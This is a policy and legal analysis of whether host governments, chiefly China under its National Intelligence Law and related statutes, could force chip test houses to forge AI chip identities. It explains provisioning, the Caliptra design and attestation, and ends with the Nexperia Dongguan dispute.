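# Government pressure on chip factories and test sites to forge AI chip identities

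## Chip identities, the sites that create them and what a government could demand

An AI chip is a processor designed to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Many of the chips in data centres have a chip identity, which consists of a secret held in one chip and a record or certificate that lets others recognise that chip. A remote computer can use this identity to check that it is dealing with a genuine Nvidia product, for example, and with one particular unit.

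Chip companies set up these identities during manufacture and testing, a step known as provisioning. The company that designs a chip rarely does this work alone. A foundry makes the chips on silicon wafers, and a test house, known in the industry as an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), packages and tests them. The government of the country where a plant is located, its host government, may want forged identities that pass as genuine. This raises the questions of whether it could legally force the plant to make them, and how far a plant's location should affect trust in its chips. The second question has some practical importance because American export rules already rank test sites by country.

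There is no public record of a government forcing a foundry or test house to forge AI chip identities. The issue is whether a government would have the opportunity and legal power to do so. A law that would permit such an order is not evidence that anyone has given one.

### How a chip proves which chip it is

A chip's identity key is the secret, private half of a pair of mathematically linked keys. The chip signs messages with it, and anyone with the public half can check the signatures but can't feasibly work out the private half. A public key alone doesn't prove who made the chip, so the designer issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

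To check a chip, a remote computer sends it a challenge, which is a number the computer has never used before. The chip signs the number with its identity key and sends it back. An earlier reply would not match the new number, so a correct reply has to come from something that can use the key at that moment. The computer then uses the designer's public key, which it already has, to verify the certificate. When the signed reply also reports what software the chip is running, engineers call the exchange attestation.

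The security study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a working chip identity system in Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU has a unique key, set in tiny fuses during manufacture, that only one small security processor inside the chip can read. The GPU derives a second key from a fused secret and a measurement of its start-up software, and signs its reports with that second key. A chain of five certificates links the second key to Nvidia's root certificate. The checker uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case somebody has tampered with the one it receives, and uses an online Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. It requests the report only after these checks, then compares the report's 64 measurement records with Nvidia's reference values.

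This shows that Nvidia vouched for a key and that something with access to the key answered, but not that only one device has the key. A cloned identity is a real chip's identity copied so that a second device can pass as that chip. A forged identity is any identity that passes as genuine though nobody issued it honestly to a real chip, including a clone. A remote checker sees a valid signature whether the identity was cloned or forged in another way.

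### From wafer to final test

Nvidia publishes few specifications for its system, so Caliptra, an open design, is easier to follow through the factory. Caliptra is a security block for data-centre chips, including GPUs. The industry group CHIPS Alliance (2024) develops it, and AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contribute to the specification. This section takes the order of work from CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*.

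A chip fresh from the foundry has no identity. Its fuses, which can be written only once, are blank. While the chips are still on the wafer, a tester sorts good ones from bad and writes the passwords that control later steps. Workers then cut the wafer and package the good chips, often at another plant. At final test, the tester moves each chip into a manufacturing state, and the chip receives its unique secret. Manufacturers may choose a different stage for this, but the guide's worked example uses final test. The chip computes its identity key from the secret and produces a certificate request. The tester carries the request to a locked signing machine on an isolated factory network. The machine checks that the request is authentic and signs the certificate. Finally, the tester switches the chip into its production state, which is irreversible and closes ordinary debugging access.

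Whether the site ever sees the secret depends on where the secret comes from. Caliptra allows two sources: a random-number generator inside the chip, or an outside machine that makes the number and loads it. Flashbots, a blockchain research group, objects to the second in *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains, because whoever makes a key outside the chip can keep a copy. Making it inside the chip reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it, since plant staff still handle the chip before all its protections are on. Flashbots counts as many as ten parties that may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery. Caliptra also stores the secret in scrambled form, but CHIPS Alliance still tells vendors to consider those who load the secret, and those who handle the traffic between the chip and the signing machine, as possible attackers.

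A site also reports which chips exist, a role that gets less attention than its handling of secrets. Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), who work at Intel, describe a flow in which the test house reads each chip's public key, enters it in a signed list with the chip's identifier, and sends the list to a separate certificate facility. The facility returns certificates, which the test house installs. Because certificates contain no manufacturing secrets, the Intel engineers see no added risk of exposure in doing this at a third party's plant, which seems right as far as secrecy is concerned. But the certificate facility has only the list as evidence that a chip exists, and the signature protects the list from tampering in transit without preventing the test house from adding a false entry.

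A third arrangement puts the signing machine on the factory floor. OpenTitan, an open-source project for security chips (not AI accelerators), plans to do this in *Device Provisioning*. OpenTitan's engineers trust only the chip and the locked signing machine to keep secrets, not the foundry or the test house.

| Who makes the secret | Who signs the certificate | What the test site has |
|---|---|---|
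| An outside machine, which loads it into the chip | The designer's facility or a machine on site | Possibly a copy of the secret, unless it arrives encrypted for that chip alone |
| The chip | A separate facility | Public keys and the list of chips |
| The chip | The designer's locked machine on site | Public keys, the list of chips, and physical custody of the machine that signs |

The OpenTitan plan assumes that the foundry and the test house will not collude to defeat the step in which the signing machine recognises a real chip, though the engineers considered some mitigations in case they do. That assumption is reasonable for two separate companies with reputations to lose. It looks weaker when both plants are in one country, because a single government could give orders to both.

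### Why a government might want false identities

Smuggling is the most concrete motive for forging chip identities. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips through a reseller. The smuggler kept them in a Malaysian data centre until inspectors were satisfied, and the chips then went to China. The smuggler didn't need to fake the chips' identities because nobody was checking them remotely. When the paper was written in December 2024, exporters and American officials had no reliable way to know who held a chip after export.

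Remote checks would make chip identities worth forging. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains the leading idea, in which servers at known locations send a chip challenges and time its signed replies. Because signals travel at a limited speed, each delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server, and several servers together can narrow down the chip's location. The scheme fails if someone can load the chip's key onto another chip, which then answers from the approved location while the first one works elsewhere. A registry likewise cannot distinguish a smuggled chip from a registered one if both carry the same identity.

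Other proposals also rely on chip identities. O'Gara and colleagues discuss signed reports of how much computation a chip has done, operating licences that name a single chip by its identifier, and limits on how many chips may connect to one another, with each chip checking its neighbours' identities. A regulator who accepts a forged identity will also accept the report signed with it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would register every high-performance AI chip at the point of manufacture, with a cryptographic identifier to track it throughout its life. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and suggests that governments could require new AI chips to attest to their location in order to work. Under rules like these, the public record of which chips exist would start with what the factory reports.

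Governments have adopted little of this so far. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 such mechanisms for feasibility and found that the ones most needed to verify treaties are also the least mature. Much of the gain from forging an identity therefore lies in the future. Forging one now may still be worthwhile, because a Caliptra chip cannot renew the identity it receives during manufacture, and a false identity created today could still be in circulation when a registry opens.

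Espionage gives governments a motive to forge chip identities even without new rules, because cloud customers already use attestation to decide whether to send confidential data to a remote machine. Flashbots points out that someone who kept a copy of a chip's key could convince a customer that their data was going to protected hardware, and then read it.

### States as attackers in the supply chain

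Writers on hardware governance take hostile states seriously, including states that host the factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the concern that state actors may try to subvert governance mechanisms during chip production, such as by inserting a backdoor, a hidden weakness in the product. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) studies chips that could enforce agreements between countries. It treats the participating states as the main attackers, so it calls for outside oversight of factories. It also notes that governments may be able to influence companies under their jurisdiction to falsify records. That is the closest the literature comes to discussing identities forged on government orders, but the remark concerns a census of existing chips and the search for secret data centres, not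 provisioning at a test house.

Hardware engineers have raised a similar concern. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) treats the test facility as a possible attacker that registers a counterfeit chip under a genuine chip's identifier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the study on agreements between countries, calls for devices that resist tampering by states and a supply chain monitored to every party's satisfaction. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes among its design goals for such devices that nobody should be able to use a stolen key to falsify a chip's claims.

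According to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), companies do not typically design the security features of commercial chips to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. CNAS distinguishes attackers who spend little, attackers who will spend heavily but want to avoid discovery, and attackers who do not mind discovery. A host government that gives a secret order to a test house belongs in the second group, but it has a large advantage over most attackers there. Much of the protection that CNAS and others discuss guards a finished chip against its user, whereas a test house handles the chip before that protection is complete, with the designer's permission.

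Two remedies for stolen keys work less well when the thief is a government acting through the factory. The first is revocation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that untrusted manufacturing makes keys harder to manage, but argues that a theft does no permanent damage because designers can cancel stolen keys. However, a designer can cancel only the keys it knows were stolen, and a successful ban on disclosure would keep it from finding out. The second remedy, from Caliptra, lets a buyer add fresh randomness to the chip on delivery, so that a secret copied earlier in the factory is no longer enough to impersonate it. CHIPS Alliance intends this for a buyer who wants to defend the chip, so it helps an honest data centre against a spy but does much less for a regulator trying to catch a smuggler, since the buyer may be part of the scheme.

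These works mostly assume that the factory is dishonest and cover what engineering can do about it. How an honest company might come to act dishonestly is a separate question, and one possible cause is a legal order.

### Four things a state may demand

Compulsion is the general word for making a company act by legal order, threat of penalty or other state pressure. Officials can use it to seek very different things.

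The mildest demand is for existing records, such as customer names, test results or the list of chips in a lot. The next is for help with access, which means the company must unlock a system, explain how it works, or let officials connect to it. A demand to change the product goes further, because the company must make something different from what its customer ordered. An example of what such a change could produce is the Clipper chip of the 1990s, a security chip with a built-in way for officials to reach private data, according to CNAS. However, the American National Security Agency designed that chip itself and did not order an unwilling manufacturer to change a product. The last demand is for a false statement, which means the company must tell somebody else, in its own name or with its own equipment, something it knows to be untrue, for example by issuing a certificate for a chip that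 does not exist.

A power to demand information does not include a power to order deception. For example, a tax inspector's power to demand a company's accounts does not allow the inspector to make the company send false accounts to its shareholders. The power to demand accounts exists so that the state can learn the truth, and the company can comply fully without deceiving anyone. An order to deceive would require the company to act against people to whom it owes contractual duties, and possibly duties under criminal law. A lawyer would expect the law to authorise such an order in clear words, and a clause about "documents and information" does not do so.

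Some statutes use the words "assistance" or "cooperation" without listing what they include, so a government could read them to cover nearly anything. How courts and officials apply such a clause then matters more than its wording.

The other complication is that an identity key is itself information. If a test house has copies of its chips' keys, officials can get them through an ordinary demand for information and then make clones without asking the company to lie. If the chips made their own keys and the site never had them, the same demand yields only public keys and serial numbers, which cannot sign, and the government would need one of the stronger powers. How much the legal gap between the first demand and the last protects a designer therefore depends on its provisioning scheme, which the designer can strengthen whatever the law of the host country.

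### The test demand and the five questions

It is easier to compare countries if each government is assumed to give the same order. In the hypothetical case used here, a site is testing a lot of 10,000 AI chips for a foreign designer, and the host government orders it to hand over copies of any secrets it holds, issue 200 extra identities, and tell no one. This report calls that order the test demand. No government is known to have made it.

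The first part is a demand for information, and how much the government would learn depends on the provisioning scheme. The second is a demand for a false statement. To issue the certificates, the site would have to report chips that do not exist if a separate facility does the signing, or misuse the signing machine if there is one on the premises. The third part is a secrecy order, a legal ban on telling customers or the public about a government demand. Without it, the designer could learn of the demand, revoke the 200 certificates and stop sending work to the site.

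The numbers are arbitrary but chosen to be plausible. Two hundred identities are 2 per cent of the lot and would cover a twelfth of the chips in the Malaysian case. O'Gara and colleagues give clusters of more than 100,000 chips as an example of the scale at which leading developers train their models. To cover a cluster of that size, a government would have to repeat the order many times, and each repetition would add people who know about it and records that might not match.

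Five questions then apply to each country's law.

1. Who is bound? A law may reach every company on the territory, only certain industries, or individual employees as well. It may matter too that the site's ultimate parent company is based elsewhere, since the owner's government may have a say of its own.

2. What can officials demand? The answer should place the law among the four kinds of demand, and a law that stops at information fails to support the second part of the test demand.

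3. Who authorises the demand? A judge who must approve an order in advance may ask why a test house should deceive its customer. An official who signs alone need not face that question.

4. Is the demand secret? Some laws forbid disclosure in every case, some only when officials ask for it, and some not at all. A ban may or may not leave room for the company to consult a lawyer or its own head office.

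5. What does refusal cost? A fine that is small beside the value of the designer's business gives a company reason to resist, and prison for a manager or the loss of an operating licence gives it reason to comply. Penalties outside the statute count here as well. A plant cannot move, and it depends on its host government for permits, electricity and customs clearance, so a company might give in to an order that it could have defeated in court.

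## China's security laws and test houses on the mainland

China has several laws that oblige companies to help its security agencies. People cite one of them, the National Intelligence Law of 2017, in nearly every argument about Chinese technology, usually as proof that a Chinese company must spy when officials tell it to. The law gives officials considerable power over a test house, but it never mentions the kind of help needed to forge chip identities. Lawyers and China scholars disagree about whether that omission matters in a one-party state.

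### The National Intelligence Law

The National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) has 32 articles and took effect on 28 June 2017. Legislators amended it in April 2018, in a decision that revised six laws. JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), a Japanese translation that Japan's trade promotion agency updated in March 2026, lists no later amendment, so the law seems not to have changed since 2018.

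Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they know of it. Article 10 lets the intelligence agencies use whatever methods and channels they need, in China and abroad. Article 14 lets them ask organisations and citizens for "necessary support, assistance and cooperation".

"Ask" may be too weak a word there. The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean "request" or "require", and translators differ. One English version of the law uses "require". *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020) uses "request". In that order, the FCC, the American telecoms regulator, barred the use of a federal subsidy fund to buy Huawei equipment. The FCC was arguing that the law is dangerous, so it had no reason to soften the verb.

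Articles 16 and 17 are less well known but may be more useful to an official visiting a factory. Article 16 lets intelligence staff with the right papers enter restricted places, question people, and examine or collect relevant files, materials and items. Article 17 lets them use or requisition an organisation's vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and install equipment there if needed. They must return everything afterwards and pay for any loss.

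The law also limits the agencies. Article 8 requires them to respect the lawful rights and interests of organisations, and Article 19 forbids them to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets. A company that thinks an agency has broken the law can report it under Article 27, and officials who abuse their powers face punishment under Article 31. But these remedies apply only after the fact, and no article requires a judge to approve a demand or lets a company challenge one in court before complying.

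Article 28 of the Intelligence Law sets surprisingly light penalties for anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work. The intelligence agency can recommend that the person's employer discipline them, or the police or state security can issue a warning or detain them for up to 15 days. If the obstruction amounts to a crime, China's Criminal Law applies. It allows up to three years in prison for deliberately obstructing national security work without violence, but only if the consequences are serious. The Intelligence Law doesn't specify a fine for companies or a penalty for simply declining to help.

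### The other security laws

The National Intelligence Law is one of China's many national security laws. A May 2025 government white paper lists 16 leading ones, according to WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses. Besides the Intelligence Law, the following five are the most likely to come up at a test house.

| Law and article | Who must help | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|
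| National Security Law (2015), Article 77 | Every citizen and organisation | Necessary support and assistance to the police, state security and the military, and evidence of threats to national security |
| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023), Articles 26 and 32 | Anyone with relevant information in an espionage investigation | Documents, data and truthful answers |
| Counter-Terrorism Law (2015), Article 18 | Telecoms and internet companies | Technical interfaces and decryption |
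| Cybersecurity Law (amended version in force since 2026), Article 30 | Network operators | Technical support for national security work and criminal investigations |
| Data Security Law (2021), Article 35 | Any organisation or individual with the data | Data that the police or state security need for the same purposes |

China Daily's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) gives an English text of that law, a framework statute whose duties are as general as those in the Intelligence Law. Officials could cite one more article in a demand letter, but the law adds little else to the demand.

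The Counter-Espionage Law is more detailed and more forceful. In China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the revised definition of espionage in Article 4 covers state secrets, intelligence and any other document, data, material or article related to national security. During an investigation, people must answer truthfully and hand over what officials ask for. Anyone who deliberately obstructs the officers faces up to ten days' detention and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan. The law firm Zhong Lun tells foreign enterprises in *Navigating China's National Security Compliance* that the statute gives the security organs procedures for investigating espionage and obtaining evidence. That fairly describes the law's purpose, and forging the identities of AI chips is hard to fit within it. But the same law makes it dangerous for a test house to tell anyone abroad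 what has happened.

The Counter-Terrorism Law's requirement to provide technical interfaces and decryption is the most intrusive in the table, but it applies to telecoms and internet companies, not test houses. The Cybersecurity Law applies more widely because its definition of a network operator includes anyone who owns or manages a network, as a modern test house does. Legislators amended this law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. They raised penalties and added an article on AI, but left the duty of technical support unchanged except for moving it from Article 28 to Article 30. FDD (2024), a Washington think tank, told a congressional committee that the duty leaves data on networks built with Chinese technology open to state interference and "malicious disruption". The article requires support for lawful security work and does not define what support includes.

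The Data Security Law requires the police and state security to go through "strict approval procedures" before they collect data, but the approval comes from within the state, not from a court. A company that refuses to cooperate faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (roughly US$70,000), which a large test house could easily afford, and its responsible managers face smaller fines. The American National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warns companies that these laws give Beijing wider legal grounds to access and control data that American firms hold in China.

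### The test demand at a mainland test house

If officials brought the test demand to a plant in Suzhou, they could easily find a legal basis for the first part, copies of any secrets the site holds. Article 16 of the Intelligence Law covers files and materials, and Article 35 of the Data Security Law covers data. A list of identity keys is plainly data, although a site whose chips make their own keys has no such list to give.

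The second part, the 200 extra identities, is harder. Officials would cite Article 14 of the Intelligence Law, backed by the general duty in Article 7, and perhaps Article 77 of the National Security Law. These provisions cover support and assistance, but none mentions making or changing a product, or certifying anything.

An official could argue that issuing a certificate is a form of assistance and that the agency decides what is necessary. The wording doesn't rule that out, but other parts of Chinese law count against it. When legislators wanted intrusive help from telecoms companies, they wrote "technical interfaces and decryption" into the Counter-Terrorism Law. Similarly, Article 15 of the Intelligence Law explicitly lets the agencies use technical surveillance and "identity protection measures", which presumably means cover identities for their own people, and requires strict approval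 for both. It would be odd if Article 14, which requires no such approval, also contained an unwritten power to make companies create false identities for machines. Article 7 also requires help "in accordance with the law", and a test house that certified nonexistent chips would be breaking its contract and possibly committing fraud.

The purpose of the order also matters, because Articles 7 and 14 only cover help with intelligence work. Forging an identity to read a foreign customer's data would count as intelligence work on almost any definition. Forging one so that a Chinese AI company can run smuggled chips looks more like industrial policy. Article 2 makes this distinction less clear, since it says that intelligence work also serves sustainable economic and social development and other major national interests. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future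 intelligence competitions* likewise interprets the law as making the intelligence agencies serve Party rule and the state's economic and social interests. But Article 2 is about supplying intelligence for those ends, and forging chip identities for them goes further than that.

Officials might avoid the question by doing the work themselves. Article 17 lets them requisition sites and install equipment, so they could take over the room where the signing machine stands and ask the company only not to interfere. They would then be demanding access rather than a false statement, and the text supports a demand for access much better. However, the article lists vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and a signing machine that belongs to a foreign designer is not obviously any of these. The machine would also check that each request came from a genuine chip. If a separate facility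 abroad signs the certificates, officials would have no signing machine on the mainland to requisition.

Chinese law supports the third part, secrecy, most clearly. The duty of silence in Article 7 applies automatically, without a secrecy order, and has no exception for a lawyer, a customer or a head office abroad. Leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work carries up to 15 days' detention under Article 29, but China's Criminal Law sets far heavier penalties. A person who illegally gives state secrets to an organisation outside the country normally faces five to ten years in prison, and can face life in the most serious cases. An engineer who warned an American chip designer about the test demand might well be charged with this crime.

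A manager in Suzhou would therefore risk much more by telling the designer than by refusing to forge the identities. On the face of the statutes, refusing carries a short detention or a modest fine, with prison only if the consequences are serious, while telling the designer could mean years in prison. There is evidence that the authorities use the powers that carry the heavier penalty. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson 2025), a briefing for Sweden's National Knowledge Centre on China, notes that several foreigners working in China have been detained under the Counter-Espionage Law. The manager's silence would be a worse problem for the designer than the manager's compliance, because the designer cannot revoke false certificates it never hears about.

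### Foreign owners and local staff

Foreign-owned plants are also subject to these laws. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, concludes that the Intelligence Law covers every company established in China, whoever owns it. The law applies to "all organizations and citizens" without defining an organisation. A draft from May 2017 listed the bodies it covered, including enterprises, but the final text replaced the list with the general word "organizations".

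Under the same analysis, the law doesn't cover the foreign parent, since a company based abroad doesn't acquire Chinese nationality by owning a Chinese subsidiary. (The law's reach to Chinese companies' plants abroad matters for Malaysia.) Mannheimer Swartling worked from an English translation and principles of international law, and did not try to predict how Chinese courts would interpret the text. Carlsson reached the same conclusions in 2025, but she drew on the firm's report, so her work isn't independent confirmation. The American government agrees at least about foreign companies in China. It told the FCC, in a letter the FCC quotes, that the duty to cooperate applies to both foreign and Chinese companies operating there.

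Chinese employees have their own duty as citizens. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that the laws may compel Chinese nationals working for American firms to assist in intelligence efforts. Foreign employees are not citizens under Article 7, but Carlsson points out that officials can pressure people through their family or property in China, whatever passport they hold.

The parent company is free to forbid its subsidiary to cooperate with a government order, but the people who know about the order have a duty not to tell head office. A company policy against forging identities therefore can't do much about such orders, though it is worth having for other reasons.

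Officials may not need the company's cooperation. The FCC cites a 2012 House intelligence committee report warning that Chinese agencies could bypass a company's leadership and "need only recruit working-level technicians or managers." The committee was writing about Huawei, but a test floor seems at least as exposed to this kind of recruitment. One technician with access to the right machine might copy a file of keys, but creating 200 identities with matching records would probably take more people.

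Ownership makes some difference to how a company can respond to government pressure. The FCC argues that a company with its headquarters in China is more open to pressure than the Chinese affiliate of a foreign company, citing Google, which closed its Chinese search engine rather than keep censoring results. A company based in Beijing or Shenzhen could hardly have done the same. But a test house cannot leave as easily as Google did, because it must first find a buyer for its plant.

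### How much does the wording matter?

Most of the debate about these laws has been about whether China could force Huawei to put backdoors into telecoms networks. Forging chip identities raises a similar question, since in both cases the state would want a company to betray its customers through the product it sells them.

The broadest reading is common in political writing. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, says Article 7 announced that China would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world, though the text of Article 7 is not that specific. In *What China Wants*, an article that the FCC quotes, the former American national security adviser H. R. McMaster likewise writes that the law declares that all Chinese companies must collaborate in gathering intelligence.

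The law firm Zhong Lun argued the opposite in a 37-page opinion for Huawei, which the company submitted to the FCC in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, summarizes the opinion's main claims for the Financial Times, with replies from other lawyers. The firm mainly argues that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor. It also says that intelligence agents cannot make a company act against its legitimate interests, and that the state may demand help with counter-espionage only for clear and specific goals. Its further argument that the Intelligence Law does not apply to Huawei's staff and subsidiaries abroad is irrelevant to a plant in Suzhou.

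The first claim is correct but incomplete. It also applies to chip identities, since no law empowers the authorities to demand a false certificate. Lester Ross, a partner at the American law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it leaves out the wider duty to cooperate with intelligence work. That is a reasonable complaint about an opinion meant to reassure foreign governments. It shows that nobody outside the Chinese state can rule out that the duty includes backdoors, though it doesn't prove that it does.

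The claim about legitimate interests is weaker. The safeguards exist on paper, in Articles 8 and 19, but Yang found no public example of a company that refused a request from Beijing and stayed in the country. A partner at a Chinese law firm, who declined to be named, told Yang that China has no such path for litigation. Zhong Lun answered that such cases are rare, so the lack of published precedent is normal. Both may be right. In a system that punishes disclosure, there would be few or no reported cases whether companies always comply, sometimes refuse quietly or seldom receive such demands.

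Yang's one concrete case predates all of these laws. The journalist Shi Tao received a ten-year sentence in 2005 after Yahoo gave the authorities information about his emails. The case is good evidence that a foreign company in China will hand over data against its customer's interests, but the information was true, so the case isn't evidence that a company would make false statements.

Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, also submitted a statement on the question. The blog post *Huawei* (2019) quotes Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University who disagrees with deLisle, as saying that deLisle's views "largely support" Huawei's position. A scholar's agreement makes the narrow reading harder to dismiss as paid advocacy. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* dismisses the Zhong Lun opinion in roughly those terms, pointing out that one of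 its two authors belongs to the Communist Party and that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment or prison. This is a good reason not to treat the opinion as independent, but it doesn't show an error in it. Sinopsis has a stronger objection to Huawei's presenting a review by the British firm Clifford Chance as outside support, because the review carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

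Clarke wrote more than ten pages on the Zhong Lun opinion and found it unconvincing, partly because it concentrates on what the central government can demand and leaves out provincial and local governments. That omission matters for a factory, which needs the goodwill of local officials. Clarke also argues, more broadly, that law does not constrain the Chinese state. He calls China "a Leninist state that does not recognize any limits to government power" and says it has many ways to pressure a company besides prosecuting it. Paul Haswell, a partner at Pinsent Masons in Hong Kong, similarly told Yang that a company that refuses the state will face consequences regardless of the law.

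The FCC agreed with this view. It doubted that Chinese courts were independent enough to interpret the Intelligence Law impartially, and quoted the president of the Supreme People's Court, who had told judges to resist the Western idea of judicial independence. It also noted that Huawei's own expert on Chinese law had conceded that his opinion did not consider political realities. The FCC's conclusions deserve somewhat less weight, though, because it did not have to settle what the law means. It was deciding whether to let subsidies pay for Huawei equipment, and it held that the risk was too great even if a more benign reading was possible. A regulator can reasonably act on that standard, but it is lower than showing that the law compels anything.

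If Clarke is right, the lack of a clause about false certificates protects nobody, and neither side can settle much by pointing to the statute's wording. But a government without limits could order anything, so his argument doesn't help predict which orders are likely. Whether Beijing would want to forge chip identities, and would risk its test houses' export business to do so, depends on what it stands to gain and lose in each case. Party control inside companies is also less uniform than the argument may suggest. Hawes (2022), a law lecturer in Sydney, found that private firms have largely co-opted their Party committees to serve the firms' commercial interests. If so, a test house's committee might be as anxious as its management to keep a foreign customer, though it would still be poorly placed to refuse the Ministry of State Security.

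Murray Scot Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) describes a move from defence to offence. Earlier security laws mostly required citizens to help protect the state, for example by reporting spies, while the 2017 law requires them to help the state's own intelligence operations. The law's text supports this reading, since Article 10 covers work abroad and Article 14 is not confined to investigations of a threat. A demand that a test house forge a chip's identity is therefore closer to the subject matter of this law than to that of the counter-espionage rules, because forging an identity to get at a foreigner's data is an offensive operation. Tanner also calls the new obligations "ill-defined and open-ended", and this vagueness leaves room for both readings of Article 14.

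Jeremy Daum, who founded the translation site China Law Translate, argues that Article 7 has no enforcement mechanism and may never have required active help. The structure of the law gives him some support. Article 7 is one of the general principles, and the penalties in Article 28 are for obstruction, which normally means getting in the way. A test house that only declined to forge certificates would not be doing that. His reading fits Article 14 less well, because that article says people are to provide support and assistance, which requires them to act. The security agencies also decide for themselves, at least at first, whether a refusal counts as obstruction.

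Daum's and Clarke's views are fairly compatible, though they seem opposed. Daum thinks Article 7 requires little, and Clarke thinks the state's power never depended on it. Carlsson writes that the duty to help is nothing new, and that companies find it hard to resist because of basic power relations and custom rather than any statute. The Canadian government and Sinopsis also describe the law as writing down existing practice. If they are right, repealing Article 7 would leave a test house in Suzhou about as exposed as it is today. The better reason for caution about mainland sites is that no independent body can stop an improper order or make it public. Article 7 may get so much of the attention because a single sentence of statute is easier to quote.

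The law clearly supports the first and third parts of the test demand, but its wording on the second favours the company. However, the company has no reliable forum for that argument. The dispute also doesn't show what officials have actually done, and none of its cases involves a chip test house or a forged chip identity. Newer rules, including the State Council's 2026 decrees on supply chains, give officials other ways to pressure a plant.

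### What is still tested on the mainland

The danger also depends on which chips pass through mainland plants, and fewer American AI chips appear to do so than before. Designers rarely publish which site tested which product, so this has to be inferred from company announcements.

King Yuan Electronics, a Taiwanese test house, is the clearest case because it is a major tester of Nvidia's AI chips, according to the Taipei Times (2024). On 26 April 2024 it announced that it would sell its entire 92.16 per cent stake in King Long Technology, its subsidiary in Suzhou, for about 4.9 billion yuan (US$675 million). The company's reasons were overcapacity and a drastic reshuffling of the chip supply chain amid geopolitical conflict, according to an editorial in the Taipei Times (2024). Tom's Hardware's *Top semiconductor company leaves China due to U.S. sanctions, cut-throat competition* also lists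 stronger competition as a reason. In its stock exchange filing, King Yuan Electronics cited "many uncertainties" about the subsidiary's operating environment, Fortune (2024) reported. The company also pointed to American restrictions on China's chip industry.

These are mostly business reasons. "Many uncertainties" could refer to Chinese security law, but could just as well refer to falling prices and American sanctions, and nothing in the reports suggests that officials had asked the plant to tamper with chips. The sale is better evidence of where the industry expects to test AI chips. King Yuan said it would bring NT$16.6 billion back to Taiwan and spend it on factories, advanced test equipment and research. In May 2026 it opened a test plant in Singapore.

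ASE, the world's largest test house and also Taiwanese, had reduced its presence in China earlier, without leaving altogether. In December 2021 it agreed to sell four mainland plants to Wise Road Capital, a Beijing investment firm, for about US$1.5 billion. ASE presented the sale as a way to use its resources better, so this sale, too, is little evidence of security concerns.

Other advanced chips are still packaged and tested on the mainland. AMD sold 85 per cent of its Suzhou test plant to the Chinese company TongFu in 2016 and remained a customer. Intel has a large plant in Chengdu, and said in October 2024 that it would add packaging and testing for server processors there. Servers that hold AI accelerators also need these processors, and cloud companies use attestation on both. A processor identity forged in Chengdu could therefore matter to somebody who rents AI computing power, even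 if every accelerator in the data centre came from Taiwan.

Chinese firms design and test China's own AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series, under Chinese jurisdiction, so a foreign inspector would have no independent designer to rely on. This hardly matters while nobody abroad has to count the chips, but it would matter a great deal under an international agreement that required every country to register its AI chips.

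The Suzhou plant that King Yuan sold also stayed open. According to the South China Morning Post, the buyers included an investment fund of the Suzhou Industrial Park, a private equity fund for Shanghai's state-owned enterprises, and TongFu. Designers who followed King Yuan to Taiwan or Singapore moved their chips out of mainland officials' reach. Any who stayed in Suzhou now use a test house that has no Taiwanese parent company to object on their behalf.

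## The struggle over Nexperia's test plant in Dongguan

A parent company can also lose control of a mainland test site without selling it. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, did so in October 2025, when the managers of its Chinese plants stopped taking instructions from head office. The two sides were still fighting in Dutch and Chinese courts in December 2026. Nexperia had to admit publicly that it could no longer vouch for what its test plant was shipping, though the case involves neither AI chips nor forged identities.

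Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes more than 110 billion transistors, diodes and other basic parts a year for cars, phones and most other electronics. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (US$4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The Dongguan plant therefore belongs to a Dutch company that is owned by a Chinese one, and much of the dispute is about which of them the plant's managers should obey.

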